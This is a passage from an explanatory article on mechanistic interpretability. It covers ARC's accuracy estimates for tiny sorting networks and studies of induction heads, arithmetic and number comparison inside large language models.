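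ARC found weights, all equal to 1 or −1, that do this perfectly. If $p$ and $q$ are the values of the two neurons and $x$ is the latest number, each step replaces $p$ and $q$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p + x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - x)$$

The weights on $p$ and $q$ make up $W^{hh}$, and those on $x$ make up $W^{hi}$. At the end, the logit is $p - q$ for the first position and $q - p$ for the second. The table shows the computation with these weights for two inputs.

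| | Input 2, 5 | Input 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | ReLU(2, −2) = (2, 0) | ReLU(5, −5) = (5, 0) |
| Carried over through $W^{hh}$ | (−2, 2) | (−5, 5) |
| Added by the second number | (5, −5) | (2, −2) |
| State after the second number | ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0) | ReLU(−3, 3) = (0, 3) |
| Logits | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) |
| Answer | First position | Second position |

Just before the last ReLU, the two neurons hold $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, whatever the signs of the inputs. The logits have the same two values, so the larger logit always corresponds to the smaller number.

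The trained network is almost the same. ARC first rescales the neurons so that the entries of $W^{hi}$ become exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's outputs. All the other weights then have the same signs as in the handcrafted version, but different sizes. As a result, the two neurons no longer switch over exactly where $x_0 = x_1$. Both are active for a range of inputs around each tie, and all the errors occur there.

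For a given pattern of active neurons, the network is linear, and the second logit minus the first is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. The right answer requires $\Delta$ to be positive when $x_0$ is larger and negative when $x_1$ is larger. When only one neuron is active at the end, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee this. When both are active, it holds for every input only if $a_0 = a_1$. In the trained network, the two coefficients differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

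If $a_0$ is the larger by this amount, the input 1, 1.0002 gives a positive $\Delta$, and the network wrongly picks the second number as the smaller. Such errors occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05 per cent.

The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, so every direction in the plane of $x_0$ and $x_1$ is equally likely. The network's decision boundary differs from the line $x_0 = x_1$ by an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. This leaves two thin wedges of errors, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Together they take up

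$$\frac{2 \times 1/4{,}096}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all directions. The measured error rate is very close to this. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of the four entries in $W^{hh}$, 4 for comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ in the four regions where only one neuron is active at the end, and 11 for each of the other two regions, where it found the coefficients nearly equal. Almost nothing about the error rate remains unexplained. ARC has not measured the optimisation behind the network, but thinks 40 bits plausibly matches it, since training probably had to make those coefficients agree.

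### From 32 parameters to 432

This analysis covered all six of the network's linear regions. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Sixteen neurons that can each be on or off at each of ten steps have up to $2^{160}$ patterns of activity, although many may never occur. Checking them one by one would take far longer than sampling. It would also add more bits of surprise than the weights contain, so ARC would not accept the result as an explanation.

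The network with 32 parameters has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so need different amounts of computation. In ARC's tests on noisy copies of the network, this approach roughly matched sampling. ARC is less certain that it meets the standard for full understanding, but the analysis led to an improved set of weights, chosen by hand, that reaches 99.99 per cent accuracy.

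The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC looked for neurons in it with a recognisable function and found five that form a nearly separate circuit, in which the weights are close to 1, −1 or 0. In the table, $n_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ after the previous step and $x$ is the latest number.

| Neuron | New value | What it holds |
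|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU($n_2 + n_4$) | The largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | ReLU($x - n_2 - n_4$) | How far the latest number exceeds that |
| 7 | ReLU($n_2 + n_4 - x$) | How far the latest number falls short of the largest so far |
| 6 | ReLU($n_2 - x$) | The same shortfall, ignoring the number just before the latest |
| 1 | ReLU($n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x$) | The same shortfall, ignoring the number two places before the latest |

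Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the running maximum, the largest number so far. The other three rely on the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

which turns a subtraction into a maximum. If the weights were exact, the sequence 3, 8, 6, 1 would produce these values:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
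| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the last row, neuron 7 gives the difference between the largest number and the final 1, which is 7. Leaving out the 6 doesn't change this value, but leaving out the 8 lowers it to 5. The 8 must therefore be the largest number, and the second-largest must be 5 above 1, which is 6. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They determine the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest, but the network still has to compute the position of the second-largest.

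The running maximum starts at zero, so these neurons lose information when the second-largest number is negative. With ten Gaussian inputs, that happens about 1 per cent of the time.

Following this idea, ARC designed a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. This proves that the method works, but the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't use the same arrangement. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handcrafted version. Most of the 11 neurons outside the circuit have many strong connections, which makes their functions harder to recognise.

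The weights in the circuit are also only close to 1, −1 and 0, and the errors matter more in neurons that depend on several others. The description of the five neurons leaves out these errors, so it cannot explain why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time instead of 90 or 99. ARC therefore considers the account incomplete. It expects that a good estimate would need to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the use of symmetries, mostly by algorithm and not by hand.

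### Answers to the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success a major research breakthrough, though it thinks full understanding would be harder still.

Two readers made progress on describing the network. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in their values. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

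Martin Keane sorted the network's neurons into groups, including a set of comparators. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, ReLU zeroes a different subset of the comparators for each distance between the two positions. When the largest comes after, ReLU zeroes all of them. The network therefore seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on the order. Keane also found that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was zero, so the smaller numbers seem to cause the errors. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy.

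Someone then asked Keane to turn this description into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large input. Once this pattern is fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix. Keane was not sure that this answered the request, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for this network that matches the accuracy measured by sampling.

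The Alignment Research Center's own advances since then concern untrained networks with random weights. The method in its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate means, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations, one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling inputs, with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

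The method relies on activations being close to Gaussian and deviating only in simple ways. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cannot yet identify them. Recurrent networks like those in AlgZoo also reuse the same weights at every step, which ARC expects to make estimation much harder even for random networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) still described estimation for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

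That announcement opened a contest on random networks and encouraged entrants to use AI. According to jamesrahenry, one of the contestants, nearly every report in the last wave of the first phase said that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. The networks in that phase had 32 layers, and carefully designed sampling outperformed purely analytic methods.

An internal OpenAI model has also disproved a conjecture closely related to the matching sampling principle. ARC had conjectured that mechanistic methods could always do slightly better than sampling, so that their squared errors, added up over ever larger budgets, would have a finite total. For sampling the total is infinite, because the squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$ and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues,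 December 2026) presents the model's counterexample and proof, along with several problems where the improvement is possible. The result leaves open the weaker claim that mechanistic methods can always match sampling.

### Proofs of accuracy

A mechanistic estimate carries no guarantee, unlike the proofs that Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had earlier used as their standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy.

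ARC, which supported this work, describes a trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its bound. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a bound of at least 0 per cent accuracy takes no work to prove. Someone who knows the network's structure can prove a better bound at the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. A false account of the mechanism cannot produce a valid proof, which is an advantage over tests that only compare outputs.

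However, the bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of the small effects it doesn't calculate exactly. In a made-up example, the right answer's logit leads by 3, and 100 minor interactions can each change the lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they reduce it by 10, so a proof that uses only these limits can't guarantee the right answer. If the changes are independent and each averages zero, their total has a standard deviation of at most 1, and the right answer almost always stays ahead.

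ARC's estimates can assume independence until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Wu (2024) used this approach in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* to estimate the average probability that the same transformer gives to the correct answer. Wu's method roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

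But such an estimate can be wrong if the network has structure that the estimate leaves out. If all 100 interactions in the example depended on the same input, they could reduce the lead together, and an estimate that treated them as independent would be far too optimistic. ARC accepts this risk because it thinks proofs will be unworkable for large networks, since it often isn't feasible to prove that a network has no hidden structure, even when it is reasonable to assume it has none.

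### Several explanations for one network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed on tiny networks that an explanation can pass the usual causal tests without being unique. When several incompatible algorithms pass, the tests can't establish which one the network uses.

ARC's standard does not require a single true algorithm. It measures how well an explanation accounts for the network's accuracy, and surprise accounting can rank rival explanations on the same scale, as it did for the circuit of logic gates. Many proposed algorithms solve the task perfectly. If the network makes mistakes, such an algorithm still predicts 100 per cent accuracy and explains none of the errors, so a rival that accounts for them could score better.

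Two incompatible explanations might still have the same total surprise, and this standard would then give no reason to prefer either. Scoring the rival algorithms from Méloux and colleagues this way would help show how often that happens.

### Whether the standard asks too much

Most people would probably say they understand the one-layer sorting network once they know the successor rule and have seen it in the QK and OV circuits. They could not use this knowledge to calculate whether the network sorts 99.5 or 99.8 per cent of lists correctly, so their explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard. One can object that exact accuracy depends on many small irregularities in the weights, and that nobody needs to know them all to understand the procedure. A rough account can still be useful. Researchers expected trouble with large gaps because they knew the successor rule, and leave-one-out maxima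 were enough for ARC to design a better network than the trained one.

In another respect, the standard is weaker than what most people mean by understanding. ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, and accepts that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An estimate could therefore match sampling even if nobody could say how the network finds the second-largest number. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

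ARC argues for the standard partly because researchers have never agreed on what a full explanation is, and a numerical target at least makes progress measurable. Its main reason is that it wants to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any sample. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

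This calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they usually occurred together, the true probability could be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A rough description of the network might omit the connection between them. The ten-parameter network has the same problem on a small scale. "It compares the two numbers" is a good summary of what that network does, but it leaves out the mismatch of one part in 2,048 that causes all of the network's errors.

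## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Training a network only to sort favours a tidy procedure, because the data follow one exact rule, every wrong output raises the loss, and none of the weights are needed for other tasks. A language model learns from text in which sums and sorted lists are rare. If a rough rule gives it the right number most of the time, replacing that rule with an exact one lowers the loss only slightly. The tidy procedures that researchers find in small networks may therefore come from the tasks, and reveal little about language models.

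The methods may not carry over either. Researchers can read whole circuits by eye in the smallest sorting networks and test those networks on every input, but they can do neither with a large language model. They also choose algorithmic tasks with known solutions, so they mostly look for procedures they can already describe.

### Induction heads at different sizes

The induction head is the best-known mechanism first found in small networks. It is the later of the two heads in the copying procedure described earlier, and it attends to the token that followed a previous occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

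Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers of different sizes and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The weights of large models are hard to read, so the researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences of tokens. Induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text). The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

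"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Ablations supported this directly in small attention-only models, but the paper described its evidence for large models as correlational and medium in strength.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the proposal on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten worked examples of a task and then a new question. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. Few heads rank near the top for both roles, but heads that score high for one tend to score fairly high for the other, so a simple ablation of one kind also damages the other.

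Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, when they kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. On the older measure, which compares losses at two tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Many function-vector heads also began training as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. The small networks were a correct guide to whether large models would contain induction heads,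 but not to how much those models would rely on them to learn a task from examples. Likewise, the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 and the sorting network have similar circuits but opposite effects on confidence.

### Addition on a helix

The rotation procedure for modular addition seems to have a counterpart in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. In all three, the activations for a number $a$ are close to

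$$C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the residual stream. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix.

In the sum 27 + 38 = 65, for example, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288 degrees on the circle with period 10, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 136.8 degrees, which add up to 234 degrees, the position of 65. The number 165 has the same position as 65 on every circle, but a different position on the line.

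To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the new sum. They then replaced the activations at that number with an approximation of those from the original sum, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose.

| Replacement activations | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real ones | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
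| Main directions of variation in the activations | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovers about 86 per cent of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix does less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplies by 1.5, for example, the helix recovers 5.16 of the full effect of 7.86, while the main directions of variation recover 6.65, so the model must also use structure that the helix leaves out.

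According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition networks, but could not isolate that step. The evidence that language models represent numbers on circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotation.

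### Addition by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and concluded that none of them uses a single algorithm for arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the circuit's middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

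Most of these neurons implement a partial rule. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Several such rules together can single out an answer that none determines alone. If one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8, only the logit of 158 is raised by all three.

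Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts on which it was most active overlapped enough with those the rule covers. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one type. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

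The two accounts of addition conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours even answers follows a wave with period 2, and one that favours answers ending in 8 could get its input from the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the neurons' inputs, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons by their outputs. Between the two is a nonlinear step that can turn a smooth wave into a rule for particular cases. In the dispute over modular addition, researchers had similarly measured neurons at different points. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as one part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several.

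Llama 3 had more relevant neurons on average for wrong answers than for right ones, but together they raised the correct logit slightly less. A rotation procedure with noisy circles could fail in the same way, so the models' mistakes do not settle the matter.

This result is mixed evidence for the objection. The circles are orderly and resemble those in small networks, but nobody has shown that a language model combines them with one compact procedure. The resemblance may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. All the models in these two studies treat a number such as 226 as one token, much as the small networks do. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model like Gemma 2, which tokenizes each digit separately, must take further steps to combine the digits.

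### Tracking a changing order

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read a series of shuffles of three or five objects and output the resulting order after each shuffle. Most of the experiments used sequences of 100 shuffles and Pythia-160M, a model already trained on general text.

A model could apply the shuffles one at a time, but Li and colleagues found no evidence of this. Some models instead seem to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

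$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Each round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so 100 shuffles need seven rounds, and Pythia-160M has 12 layers. Other models first compute whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. This rules out half the possible orders, and the models then use a pairing procedure to choose among the rest.

To test for these procedures, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in the input, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time. In models that only pair shuffles, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected from pairing. They also trained probes to read the current order from each layer, and the share of sequences on which the probes succeeded grew in roughly the same way. Both tests always pointed to the same procedure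 for a given model. Li and colleagues note that a model could pass both tests and still compute the answer somewhat differently.

This closely resembles the two classes of sorting network. Models that only pair shuffles generally perform better on longer sequences, and the order of the training data alone can determine which procedure a model learns. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the pure pairing procedure, but researchers could switch them to the other one by first training them to tell even from odd.

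So language models can learn compact procedures, and which one they learn follows patterns also seen in small networks. But before they were analyzed, these models were trained on about 900,000 shuffling sequences, with 20 passes through the data. The objection may therefore be right that the clean task produced this orderly structure. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either procedure to follow events in ordinary text.

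### Comparing and sorting numbers

Nobody seems to have worked out how a pretrained language model sorts a whole list. In the closest study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and traced how it compared them.

1. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction in its activations. The activations also form a curve, but the comparison mostly does not depend on it.
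2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second. The residual stream there then contains

$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert size into distance along them.

3. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges or register which range they are in.
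4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a signal for which number is larger.

The signal carries the position of the larger number, not its value. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. With three numbers, the model records at the second and third whether each is the largest so far, and a later attention head attends to the largest. This resembles the running maximum in ARC's 432-parameter network, although that network stores the value itself.

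The interventions show that these directions can control the answer, but the model may also compute it in other ways. The test numbers differed by at least 10, so the study does not cover close numbers, which cause much of the difficulty for small sorting networks. Finding the largest number is also only one step of sorting. To sort by repeated selection, a model would also have to skip the numbers it has already written. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* describes attention heads that pick out list items meeting a condition, and such heads might be able to do this.

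A model's internal representations can look more orderly on artificial test inputs than on ordinary text. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes to read the size of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B. A linear probe explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the numbers on artificial examples, but only 51 per cent on numbers in scientific papers. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in separate parts of its activations.

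The tools can also mislead. In 2023 Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Small that help to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by favouring years after 11. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied a newer tool to the same task. The tool is a second network that imitates the MLPs using 589,824 features, few of which are active at once. Goodfire found features that respond to large numbers, but one of the most influential favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found do depend on the starting year. Goodfire could notice this discrepancy only because others had already studied the mechanism.

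Research on how large language models sort whole lists has mostly recorded their behaviour, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. *SortBench* (2025) tested models on randomly generated lists of numbers and words, and their scores fell as the lists grew. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how a model can drop a number. Llama 3.1 8B sorted 32 numbers by writing out the smallest few, then the next few, and so on. Its first group ended at −69 and its second began at −58, so it left out −61.

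*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often dropped repeated numbers when working through the code for a textbook sorting algorithm. The successor rule also loses repeats, but the paper suggests that GPT-4 instead drops them because it gives a repeated number too low a probability after what it has already written. Without an examination of GPT-4's internals, the shared error is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

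A model's sorting procedure is easier to observe when the model sorts by issuing explicit commands. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to sort with commands that compare and swap numbers. The model sorted every list of four numbers after about 70 training steps but was not yet perfect on lists of five. Another model in the study, trained with a competing method, averaged 6.1 comparisons and 2.1 swaps on lists of four, whereas insertion sort averages 4.9 and 3. Comparing every pair in such a list takes 6 comparisons, and sorting it takes at least 1.9 swaps on average. This second model therefore probably compared nearly every pair and then moved the numbers almost directly to their places, which is closer to sorting by rank than to insertion sort.

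Algorithmic tasks can also be part of a language model's own training. Shinnick and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, report that training first on data generated by simple procedures, such as sorting, leaves a network with separable parts that help it with algorithmic tasks. This is evidence about what procedural data can add to a model, but it does not show that ordinary text produces the same structures.

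### What researchers should study first

In *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has put too much effort into scale and isolated mechanisms and too little into the algorithms that language models use. They propose a growing library of basic operations, such as induction and copy-suppression, each paired with simple tasks that require it and tools that detect it. Researchers would then study how models combine these operations. The tasks need known answers and known candidate algorithms, the same properties that make sorting useful. The case study uses graph search. Eberle and colleagues consider RASP helpful but not yet applicable to real generative models.

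The findings of Nikankin and colleagues are a problem for this programme, because if a model answers through hundreds of partial rules, a short list of operations may leave out most of what it does. Eberle and colleagues allow for heuristics among the candidates, but a list of heuristics would be much longer and might differ between models.

Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic from ambitious interpretability. The pragmatic approach works towards safety interventions through proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. It prioritizes usefulness on real models, so researchers can discover that a method works only on simple networks before they spend years refining it. The shrinking role of induction heads supports this approach, because no study of a two-layer network could have revealed that change.

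Some supporters of the ambitious approach, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, think researchers must master small models first. In a large model, nobody knows the right explanation, so a wrong one can go unnoticed, as might have happened with the features Goodfire found. Even the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo still lacks a full explanation, so a complete account of a model with billions of parameters seems far off.

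Researchers can use a partial explanation to steer a model or flag a common kind of error, and they can test on new examples whether it helps. That test doesn't work for the rare failures that concern ARC.

Research on addition gives some support to each side. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for rotation in GPT-J because earlier work had found it in a one-layer network trained on modular addition. But the results from that small network did not suggest the many partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in GPT-J.
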